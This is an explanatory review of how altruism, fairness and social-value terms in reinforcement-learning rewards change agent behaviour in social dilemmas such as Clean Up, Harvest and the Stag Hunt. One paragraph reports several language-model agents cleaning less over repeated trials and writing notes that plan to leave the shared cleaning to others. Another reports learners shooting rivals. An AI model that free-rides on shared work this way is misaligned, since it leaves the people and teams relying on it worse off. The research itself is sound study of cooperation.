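# Other-regarding preferences in reinforcement learning agents: how rewards that value others' welfare change behaviour

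## Self-interested learners, social dilemmas and preferences about others

In reinforcement learning, an other-regarding preference is a term in an agent's objective that depends on how other agents are doing. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to choose actions by trial and error. It acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Usually only the agent's own reward counts. This works well enough when the agent is alone or when all agents share one goal, but it works badly in social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all act that way. To address this, researchers have borrowed mathematical models of people's concern for one another from economics and psychology, and written a similar concern into agents' objectives.

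### How a self-interested agent learns

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: given what it observes, how likely is each action? The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, one complete run of the game. During training, later rewards usually count for less. Agent i maximises the expected value of

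Σₜ γᵗ rᵢᵗ

where rᵢᵗ is its reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one.

A Markov game models several agents sharing a world. Their combined actions determine what happens next, and each agent receives its own reward. The simplest way to train agents in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats its co-players (the other agents in the game) as part of the environment. But the co-players are learning too, so an action that worked well a thousand episodes ago may no longer work because their policies have changed. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity and note that independent learners perform worse because they ignore it, though they also cite an argument that a growing population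 can push agents to explore where they would otherwise have got stuck.

### Social dilemmas

In the textbook dilemmas, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives each player a higher reward whatever the other does, yet two defectors get less than two cooperators. In the Stag Hunt, both players get the highest reward by hunting the stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, so a player who doubts the other settles for a hare. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each does best if only the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves.

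Game theorists look for Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the Stag Hunt has a good equilibrium and a bad one.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines sequential social dilemmas for any number of players and games of many steps. A player must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates. Defecting must also bring more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), when most others do ("greed"), or in both cases. The Stag Hunt has fear, Chicken has greed and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In the longer games, cooperating takes a series of actions, such as walking to a river and cleaning it for a while, which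 an agent has to discover before it can settle on cooperating.

### Three test games and why selfish agents fail in them

Much of the evidence comes from three small games. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Clean Up, five agents share a grid with an apple field and, some distance away, a source of water. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the water, slowing apple growth and stopping it entirely past a threshold. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the water. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the apple field to do it. Agents can also fire a beam at one another. In the version used in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), a hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

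A self-interested agent has two reasons to stay among the apples rather than clean. First, the apples its cleaning produces go to whoever is in the field, so free-riding earns more reward as long as someone else cleans. Second, any reward the cleaner does get arrives many steps later, discounted and mixed with the effects of four other agents' actions, so the learning algorithm has difficulty attributing it to the cleaning.

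In McKee and colleagues' experiments, selfish populations began with negative returns because they fired the beam so often. They learned to stop firing but never learned to keep the river clean, and the group's total reward ended close to zero, at −9.9 on average. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained self-interested agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and got a total of 248 over 1,000 steps. The 95% interval, ±198 over eight runs, suggests that some groups happened to do a little cleaning. Agents that also gained from their co-players' average reward gathered 1,530 apples in the same game. Selfish learners again came last in Clean Up in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), over ten runs.

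Some current language models still have this problem. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested several models over repeated trials in a variant called OpenCleanup. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning, and their returns stayed high. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and got lower returns. After a successful trial, some agents wrote notes planning to leave the cleaning to others and concentrate on the apples. Each agent saw only its own apple rewards, which may have hidden how much those rewards depended on the team's cleaning.

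In Harvest, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and new apples grow faster where more uneaten ones remain nearby. If agents eat every apple in a patch, nothing grows there again. McKee and colleagues used a version with separate patches. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a certain, immediate reward of 1, while leaving it brings reward later only if every other agent leaves it too, so an agent that holds back may lose the apple to another.

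In experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, seven PPO agents collected 211 apples in a 1,000-step episode, eating them at step 46 on average. Selfish populations in the patch version did less badly, with 588 against 1,553 for wholly altruistic ones, so how severely the agents fail depends a good deal on the map and the rules.

With more training, the harvest can recover even if agents don't learn restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of the game in which agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes its target from play. The agents first explore, then overharvest until the field collapses. Eventually they learn to shoot their rivals, leaving so few in play that regrowth can sustain the harvest. A sustained harvest is therefore weak evidence that any agent has learned to hold back.

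Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) simplified the problem further with Escape Room, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. A door opens only if enough agents pull a lever. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point, and an agent at the open door gains 10. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the highest possible total is 9. In the later version by Mohamed and colleagues, at least half the agents must pull in the same step, so with five agents, three pull and two leave, for a total of 2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17.

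Delay plays almost no part here. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point of reward and never gains any from doing so, whatever the others do, so a self-interested learner learns not to pull it. In the original experiments, self-interested agents either stayed where they started or rushed to the closed door, and their total reward was negative. Six years later, PPO agents did no better, scoring −0.3 out of a possible 17.

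### Where preferences about others come from

Economists had already found a similar gap between how people behave and what theories of pure self-interest predict. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer. In experiments, most proposers offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and responders frequently refuse low offers. Yet in competitive markets, nearly everyone behaves as if they cared only about money.

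In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained both patterns by assuming that some people are selfish and others are inequity-averse, meaning they dislike earning less or more than others and will give up money to narrow the gap. Which type prevails depends on the game. Under certain conditions, a single selfish player can bring everyone's contributions to a public good down to zero, even if the rest care a lot about fairness. Under others, a few inequity-averse players give a selfish majority a reason to contribute. Hughes and colleagues applied the model to reinforcement learning in 2018.

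Psychologists have studied how people differ in social value orientation, which *Wherefore art thou competitors?* defines as a person's preference among ways of distributing outcomes between self and others. The term covers competitive preferences, such as mainly wanting to do better than others, as well as kind ones. McKee and colleagues represented it in learning agents as an angle, where 0° is selfish, 45° gives equal weight to self and others, and 90° is altruistic.

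They also drew on interdependence theory, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley first formulated in 1959 and stated more fully in 1978, as *Interdependence theory* recounts. Kelley and Thibaut distinguish the "given matrix", the payoffs set by the rules of a game, from the "effective matrix", the payoffs as a player weighs them before acting. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might give each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. In the given matrix, defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If one player cares only about the other's payoff, cooperation is worth 3 or 5 in its effective matrix and defection 0 or 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. The players still receive the payoffs in the given matrix, however, so an altruist who meets a defector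 values the outcome at 5 but receives 0.

A learning agent's given payoff is the environment reward, which comes from the game itself. Its effective payoff is the environment reward plus a social term that depends on others' outcomes.

### Social terms and reward shaping

Designers also add rewards for a quite different purpose. Reward shaping, in the description that *ARMS* (2026) gives, modifies the reward signal to accelerate learning. A football-playing agent that receives a reward only when someone scores will learn slowly, so the designer pays it small bonuses along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave a single agent's best policy as it was. Attach any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s of the game, and for a move from s to s′ pay

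F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is harmless because most of the bonus terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's return shifts by this same constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

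In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged in games with several players. They also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the equilibria of some game.

If the potential in Clean Up is the cleanliness of the river, an agent earns a bonus as it cleans and loses it as waste returns or the episode ends. The agent may discover cleaning sooner, but free-riding remains exactly as advantageous as before. In Escape Room, no potential-based bonus can make pulling the lever worth the penalty of 1 to a selfish agent. A social term that credits the agent with part of its co-player's reward of 10 can, because it changes the agent's objective.

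In practice, shaping may still raise or lower the performance agents reach, depending on the scenario and the potential function (*SAT-MARL*, 2020). In a game with several equilibria, like the Stag Hunt, a bonus that leaves them all unchanged could still affect which one the learners end up in.

### Measuring whether a group does well

Since a social term changes the objective, a high score on that objective does not establish that anyone is better off. Researchers therefore judge groups by environment reward. The usual measure is collective return, the sum of all agents' environment rewards over an episode, which ignores who gets what. McKee and colleagues added the median return, after finding that altruistic populations earned high totals concentrated in a few agents. Mohamed and colleagues report the lowest agent's return and Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls sharply if any agent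 gets almost nothing:

Nash welfare = exp( (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + Rᵢ) ) − 1

Here N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is agent i's return, averaged over many episodes so that agents who take turns at the unpaid job count as equals. (In Escape Room, where returns can be negative, they first add 5 to each.) Suppose five agents earn 300 between them:

| Returns | Collective return | Median | Lowest | Nash welfare |
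|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 150, 150, 0, 0, 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | about 6.4 |
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 300 | 100 | 0 | about 14.9 |

Collective return is the same in every row. The median reveals the inequality in the second row, but it is higher in the third row than under an equal split, even though two agents in the third row have nothing. Nash welfare is highest for the equal split by a wide margin.

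The gap is just as large in real runs. The Clean Up agents that gathered 1,530 apples averaged about 300 each, but the poorest earned nothing and Nash welfare was only 70. Nash welfare also has a flaw, because it can rank an equally poor group above a richer but unequal one. In Harvest, the selfish PPO agents that stripped the field had a Nash welfare of 30. Agents that gained from one another's rewards collected three times as many apples but scored under 6, because one agent got nearly all the extra.

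## Calculating how regard for others changes a game

Before training any agents, a designer can work out on paper whether a social term could change what they do. The method is to write out the effective matrix, the payoffs as the agents weigh them, and look for its equilibria. The simplest social term turns the objective into a weighted sum. For two players,

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × other's reward

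where α is the weight on others. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 is selfless.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the earlier game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Suppose first that the other player defects. If the agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5, which is worth 5α to the agent. If it defects, both get 1, which is worth 1 to the agent. Cooperating is therefore better when α is above 0.2.

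If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − α), so cooperating is better only when α exceeds 0.4.

| What happens | Worth at α = 0 | Worth at α = 0.3 | Worth at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the weight α is below 0.2, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 0.4 cooperation is best whatever the other agent does. Between the two values it becomes Chicken, where each agent wants to do the opposite of the other. In one stable outcome, one agent cooperates and the other defects. Their total reward is then 5, up from 2 under mutual defection, but the defector gets all of it. The agents may also randomise, each cooperating with probability 5α − 1, which is half the time at α = 0.3.

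In general, the threshold against a cooperator is the extra reward from defecting (greed) divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, here (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. The threshold against a defector is the reward lost by cooperating (fear) divided by the same gap, here (1 − 0)/5 = 0.2. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) defines the objective as own payoff plus a multiple of the other's, which gives thresholds of 0.667 against a cooperator and 0.25 against a defector for these payoffs. These are the same two points on a different scale.

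If fear is larger than greed, raising α takes the game through a Stag Hunt instead of Chicken. Suppose a lone defector gets 4 and two defectors get 2 each. Cooperating is then the better reply to a cooperator once α reaches 0.25, but to a defector only once α reaches 0.5. Between these values, the players cooperate if they expect each other to. Hashidate proved that when players in such games do not know how altruistic their opponent is, full cooperation and full defection can both be equilibria, even if everyone has the same, accurate beliefs about how altruism is distributed. Players who doubt those beliefs strongly enough may defect even when the beliefs are accurate.

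### Other measures of the same threshold

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained bots with different social value orientation (SVO) angles. Each bot was trained on its own reward times cos θ plus the others' average reward times sin θ. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which action is best, so an angle θ is equivalent to a weight α on others' reward when tan θ = α/(1 − α). The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to about 14° and 34°.

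Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add to each player's payoff a multiple of the social welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. They proved that it can be found by dividing the deviator's gain by the group's loss for each profitable deviation from such an outcome. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2, while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2/1 = 2. At that level, a player's own payoff counts three times (once directly and twice through the total) and the other's counts twice, so the weight on the other is 2/5, or 0.4.

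The measure also helps compare games. In a public goods game, players put money into a pot, which grows by some factor before the players split it evenly. If the pot doubles, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a selfishness level of 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten. The level is higher with ten players because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it puts in.

The selfishness level is infinite for the tragedy of the commons, where players choose how much of a shared resource to take. When players take the amount that is best for the group, taking slightly more benefits one player and barely reduces the group's payoff, so only equal weights make the exact optimum stable. Smaller weights can still get close. Suppose two players each take some share of a resource and earn that share times whatever fraction is left. Selfish players take two thirds between them, but the group earns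 the most when they take half. At α = 0.4 they take about 55% and earn 99% of the maximum.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) instead expresses the threshold as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while exchanging the rest, which is 0.6 in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Grid games have no small payoff matrix from which to calculate this share, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They first trained selfish agents, adding one player at a time, then raised the share of reward that the agents exchanged in steps until the group's total reward stopped improving.

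In a version of Harvest with seven agents, the total rose from 295 to 540 when α, now the weight on the average reward of the other six, rose from 0.67 to 0.71. In Clean Up, the total was 3,646 at 0.67 and peaked at 4,613 at 0.75. Because the weight is split among six co-players, an agent at the estimated thresholds still valued its own apple 2.5 times as much as any one co-player's in Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. After training in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples and gained only from the others' rewards.

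These estimates, from five runs per game, partly reflect how hard it is to unlearn selfish habits. When Willis and colleagues instead started with agents that had only played alone, slightly lower weights also produced cooperation, though more slowly. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards did not help. They found that total reward was highest with one defector in the group, so the game was not a social dilemma by their definition.

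### The Stag Hunt

The selfishness level of a Stag Hunt is 0 because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, but selfish learners often fail to reach it. The useful quantity for this problem is how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt the stag before it will join in.

Suppose two agents each choose to hunt or forage. If both hunt, each gets a reward of 2. An agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts. A selfish agent's expected reward is 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75.

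With a weight on the partner, both sides of the comparison change. Hunting alone now costs the agent less in its own terms, since its loss counts for less and the partner still gets 1. Foraging while the partner hunts becomes less attractive because it leaves the partner with −2. The expected values are:

- hunting: 2p + (1 − p)(3α − 2)
- foraging: p(1 − 3α) + (1 − p)

Setting them equal gives a required belief of

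p* = 0.75(1 − α)

At α = 0.5, the agent needs to believe only that its partner will hunt with probability 0.375.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) analyses a model in which each agent starts with a belief about its partner, takes the best action given that belief, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both agents' beliefs start above their thresholds for hunting, they both hunt, become more confident and keep hunting. If both start below, they settle on foraging. If only one starts above, the result depends on whose belief crosses its threshold first.

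As an illustration, suppose each starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and call an agent with α = 0.5 prosocial:

| Pair | Certain to end up hunting | Certain to end up foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points that must end in foraging. It also helps in many of the undecided cases, because a prosocial agent keeps hunting until its belief that its partner will hunt falls below 0.375, whereas a selfish agent stops at 0.75. The extra rounds give the partner time to become confident enough to join in.

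Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a general version of this result for two-player games in which joint hunting gives the highest reward, hunting alone gives the lowest, and foraging while the other hunts gives at least as much as foraging together. As either player becomes more prosocial, more starting points lead to joint hunting (its basin of attraction grows). They also showed that one agent's concern for the other can be enough on its own. Above some weight, which is at most 1, learning that starts from intermediate beliefs can settle only on joint hunting. In the example this weight is 1, so an agent with a weight of 0.5 makes joint hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a forager got 1.5 while its partner hunted alone, a weight of about 0.86 would be enough.

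In the Stag Hunt, one agent that values its partner's welfare can be enough to bring about cooperation, because both players prefer the same equilibrium. Once that agent reliably hunts, a selfish partner gets 2 by joining and 1 by foraging. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner does better by defecting against a reliable cooperator.

### Experiments with one or more prosocial agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in 2017 by comparing selfish agents with prosocial ones (α = 0.5), all trained by policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method. In the two-player matrix game, they kept the payoffs of 2 and 1 and varied the penalty for hunting alone. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging, and how often depended on the penalty. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success.

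Later work confirms that ordinary selfish learning tends towards the safe choice. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), policy gradient agents settled on hunting hare from most starting points. Agents that took their co-player's learning into account usually settled on stag, even though their rewards were unchanged. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same tendency towards hare in a two-stage version of the game, under a learning rule in which agents usually choose the best reply but occasionally make mistakes.

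Peysakhovich and Lerer then put five agents on a network, where each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star network, four outer agents play only with the agent in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt, since each outer agent needs only the centre to hunt with it. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little effect. With a penalty of −2, a selfish agent there needs at least three of its four neighbours to hunt before hunting gives it as much reward as foraging, so one committed hunter is not enough.

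The weak-link game was harder still. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Effort reduces a player's own reward, and everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all five choose it, and the best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 5. Even with all five agents prosocial and a large benefit from joint effort, they coordinated poorly. An agent that raises its effort above the group's lowest reduces its own reward and helps nobody, so caring about the others gives it no reason to raise its effort first. Untrained agents also start from a bad position, because if five players choose at random, the lowest effort averages about 0.6.

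Peysakhovich and Lerer's remaining games take many steps, and the agents learn from images of the board or screen:

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** Two agents share a 5 × 5 grid with a stag and two plants. A plant gives 1 point. An agent that steps on the stag alone loses points, but if both step on it together they get 5 each. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
- **Harvest.** This is a different game from the apple game of the same name. A young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, so they do best if both wait.
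- **Escalation.** The agents get a point each time they step together onto a marked square. If one breaks the run, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the run.
- **Escalation Pong.** Both players get a point for each hit in a rally. When one misses, the other pays a penalty that grows with the number of hits.

Prosocial preferences generally raised the environment reward in all four games, but the effect depended on the game and its risks. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can learn to cooperate for one step longer at a time.

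A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents moving at random sometimes pick mature plants, so they discover the benefit of waiting by accident. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to do the same. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag follows the nearest agent, and the hunt succeeds only if the other agent steps onto the same square at the same moment. Early in training, the chased agent is much more likely to step on the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. When both agents are prosocial, the one that isn't being chased also has an incentive to join in, because its partner's loss lowers its own reward.

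In another version the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt it because they so rarely reached it together. The calculation is the same for both versions. It shows which behaviour would be stable, but agents still have to come across that behaviour during training.

### When regard for others backfires

In a social dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this happens at any α over 0.2. The players' total reward is then higher than under mutual defection, but the prosocial agent would have got more by being selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly considered weights up to 0.5, because an agent with such a weight gives up reward only when doing so raises the total. An agent with α = 0.8 would sacrifice 1 point to give its partner 0.3.

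A prosocial agent can also lose out in a Stag Hunt if its partner doesn't adapt. Against a partner that always forages, it gets −2 every time it hunts, and it takes longer to stop hunting because its threshold is lower. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that an agent does better by being selfish with such a partner.

The social term can also slow learning. If an agent's actions barely affect its partner, the partner's reward is mostly noise. Suppose the two rewards are independent and have equal variance, and the agent's choice affects only its own reward. Setting α = 0.5 halves both the effect of that choice on the objective and the objective's variance, so the agent needs about twice as much experience to detect the effect. One remedy is to use no more weight than the game requires. In both Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues got better results at their estimated thresholds than with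 a fully shared team reward.

Traffic researchers have found more surprising failures, in which agents that care about everyone make the whole group worse off. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, gives an example with three roads. The first always takes, say, 2 minutes, and the third always takes 1. The second takes 2 minutes multiplied by the fraction of drivers using it, so 1 minute when half of them do. Only half the drivers can use the third road. If everyone is selfish, those drivers take the third road, the rest take the second, and every trip lasts 1 minute.

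If the drivers without access to the third road become altruistic, they count the delay they cause others on the second road. They then consider the second road as bad as the first, so they can move to the first to leave space. The selfish drivers switch from the third road to the second and fill that space. Half of all trips now last 2 minutes and half last 1, so the total delay is 50% higher. For roads whose delay grows linearly with traffic, this is the largest possible increase in the class of networks Brown studied. The harm disappears as the share of altruistic drivers approaches zero or 100%.

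The example relies on the altruists having fewer routes. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that adding altruists to a series-parallel network never increases total delay if everyone can use every route and no part of the network reproduces Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes traffic worse.

Altruists can also do harm in some Prisoner's Dilemmas played in large populations. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, use payoffs of 21 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection, 22 for a lone defector and 1 for its victim. Universal cooperation is slightly better than universal defection, but a lone cooperator reduces a pair's total from 40 to 23. If about 47% of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 16, which is 20% lower than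 if everyone defects. Altruists can be in equilibrium there because no small change in behaviour improves the total. However, a slight shift either way gives them a reason to move further, so learning agents are unlikely to stay at this unstable equilibrium. With the payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, each additional cooperator raises the total, so this problem can't occur.

Players who are all equally altruistic may still settle on an outcome that is worse for the group than necessary. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) study the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the group's cost at the worst equilibrium to its lowest possible cost. In games where the delay on a resource grows linearly with its number of users, the worst-case ratio rises from 2.5 when players are selfish to 3 when they count everyone's delay as much as their own.

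Caring about others' costs can keep players in an arrangement that is more expensive for all of them. Suppose ten players split the price of an expensive facility, while a cheap one that would serve them all costs 1. No selfish player gains by switching to the cheap one alone as long as the expensive facility costs 10 or less, since each pays at most 1. If players count each other's costs half as much as their own, they may stay even when it costs 20. A player that leaves pays for the cheap facility while the other nine still pay the full price of the expensive one, so leaving adds to the group's total cost. If players count others' costs as much as their own, none will leave alone at any price.

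The same reluctance to move can also keep a group in a good arrangement that selfish players would abandon. In linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the cost of the best equilibrium falls from twice the minimum to the minimum itself as players become fully altruistic. When each player picks a single resource and all have the same options, greater altruism improves the bound even for the worst equilibrium in which players don't randomise. The worst cases may also be fragile. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that an equilibrium must be fairly efficient if players strongly prefer their choices in it to those they would make in the best arrangement.

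## Choosing the form of the preference

With equal weights, the weighted sum ignores how rewards are distributed between the agents. Suppose one agent ends a game with 8 and its co-player with 2. An agent with α = 0.5 values this outcome at 5, the same as if each had received 5, or one had received 10 and the other nothing. Other social terms penalise unequal outcomes or reward particular acts, and they give the agent with 8 and the agent with 2 different reasons to change their behaviour.

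### Two versions of social value orientation

Psychologists measure a person's SVO by offering six choices, each among nine ways of allocating a resource between the person and someone else. In the formula that *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives, the angle is

arctan( (average given to other − 50) / (average kept − 50) )

People with a social value orientation angle above 57.15° are classed as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive. In a learning agent, the angle can set either how much the agent values its own and others' rewards or the ratio between those rewards that it aims for.

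The first version is the mixture that Madhushani and colleagues used, in which an agent with angle θ maximises

own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) replaced an earlier design with a preference set by an angle, which weights an agent's own reward by the angle's cosine and the others' reward by its sine. Suppose one agent receives 8 and the other 2. At 45°, both value this outcome at 7.07, which is √2 times the value of 5 they would get by weighting each reward by one half. At 90°, the agent that receives 8 values the outcome at only 2, because it counts only the other agent's reward. At −45°, an agent's objective is about 0.71 times its lead over the others, so it competes.

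The earlier version, from McKee and colleagues, sets a target. It first calculates a reward angle from what the agents actually received, then penalises the agent for missing its target:

reward angle = arctan( others' average reward / own reward )

objective = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The reward angle is 14° for the agent with a reward of 8 and 76° for the agent with a reward of 2. Both angles are 31°, or 0.54 radians, from a 45° target. If w is 0.2 per radian, each agent loses about 0.11, which leaves them with 7.89 and 1.89.

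The two versions agree in the special case where the possible outcomes form a circle around zero, because the best point for the mixture then lies exactly at angle θ, where the target version has no penalty. In most games they differ, because the reward angle depends only on the ratio of rewards. An agent with a 45° target has no penalty whether everyone gets 200 or everyone gets 2. Once the rewards are equal, it gains nothing by raising its co-players' rewards further.

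This may be why a 45° target helped so little in McKee and colleagues' experiments. In Clean Up, populations with that target had an average collective return of 1.1, barely more than selfish ones, while populations with a 90° target earned 564. In the patch version of Harvest, the 45° populations earned 666, only slightly more than selfish ones. However, McKee and colleagues chose the weight w by testing populations at 90°, so a different weight might have suited the 45° agents better.

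The problem with a 90° target is that it makes returns unequal. The penalty disappears only when an agent's own reward is negligible beside the others' average, so other agents have to collect the apples. Most agents did the work that earned no reward, while a few specialised in eating. On an equality scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same return), the 90° populations scored 0.29 in Harvest and 0.41 in Clean Up.

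*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) points out that the target version also fails when rewards can be negative. If an agent gets 1 while the others average −1, its reward angle is −45°. If it gets −1 while they average 1, the angle is also −45°, although the agent gained at the others' expense in the first case and sacrificed its own reward for theirs in the second. The mixture gives these two outcomes different values at every angle except 45°, where it weights both rewards equally.

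### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's model penalises an agent for every gap between its reward and another's. With N agents, agent i's objective is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where a is the envy weight and b the guilt weight. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. With these weights, the agent with 8 loses 0.05 × 6 and values the outcome at 7.7. The agent with 2 loses 5 × 6 and values it at −28.

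The agent with less reward would prefer that both got nothing, an outcome it values at 0. It also has a strong reason to punish. Suppose it can fire the beam from Clean Up, which takes 1 from the shooter and 50 from the target. The rewards become 1 and −42. The shooter is then ahead by 43, so it loses 0.05 × 43 through guilt and values the outcome at −1.15. Firing improves its objective by almost 27 points and reduces the pair's total reward by 51.

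With two agents, the formula is a weighted sum whose weights depend on who is ahead. An agent that is ahead maximises (1 − b) × own reward + b × other's reward, so the guilt weight b acts as an ordinary weight on the other's reward. An agent that is behind maximises (1 + a) × own reward − a × other's reward, which makes it competitive.

This changes the Prisoner's Dilemma differently from altruism. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, guilt reduces the value of defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 5 − 5b, so cooperating with a cooperator is better once b exceeds 0.4, the same threshold as for α. But a cooperator who meets a defector now gets −5a, which is always worse than the 1 from mutual defection. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however large the weights are, and with b above 0.4 the game becomes a Stag Hunt. An altruist with α above 0.4 cooperates whatever the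 other player does.

### Joining altruism to fairness

Economists have a formula that contains both concerns, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Yu Wei and colleagues, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, made it the objective of learning agents. With α as the weight on the other agent, it is

u = [ (1 − α) × own^ρ + α × other^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

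The number ρ, which can be at most 1, controls how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and inequality has no effect. (Wei and colleagues write that inequality is ignored at ρ = 0, but in their formula this happens at ρ = 1.) As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean, like the Nash welfare measure, which is zero if either agent has nothing. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller reward counts.

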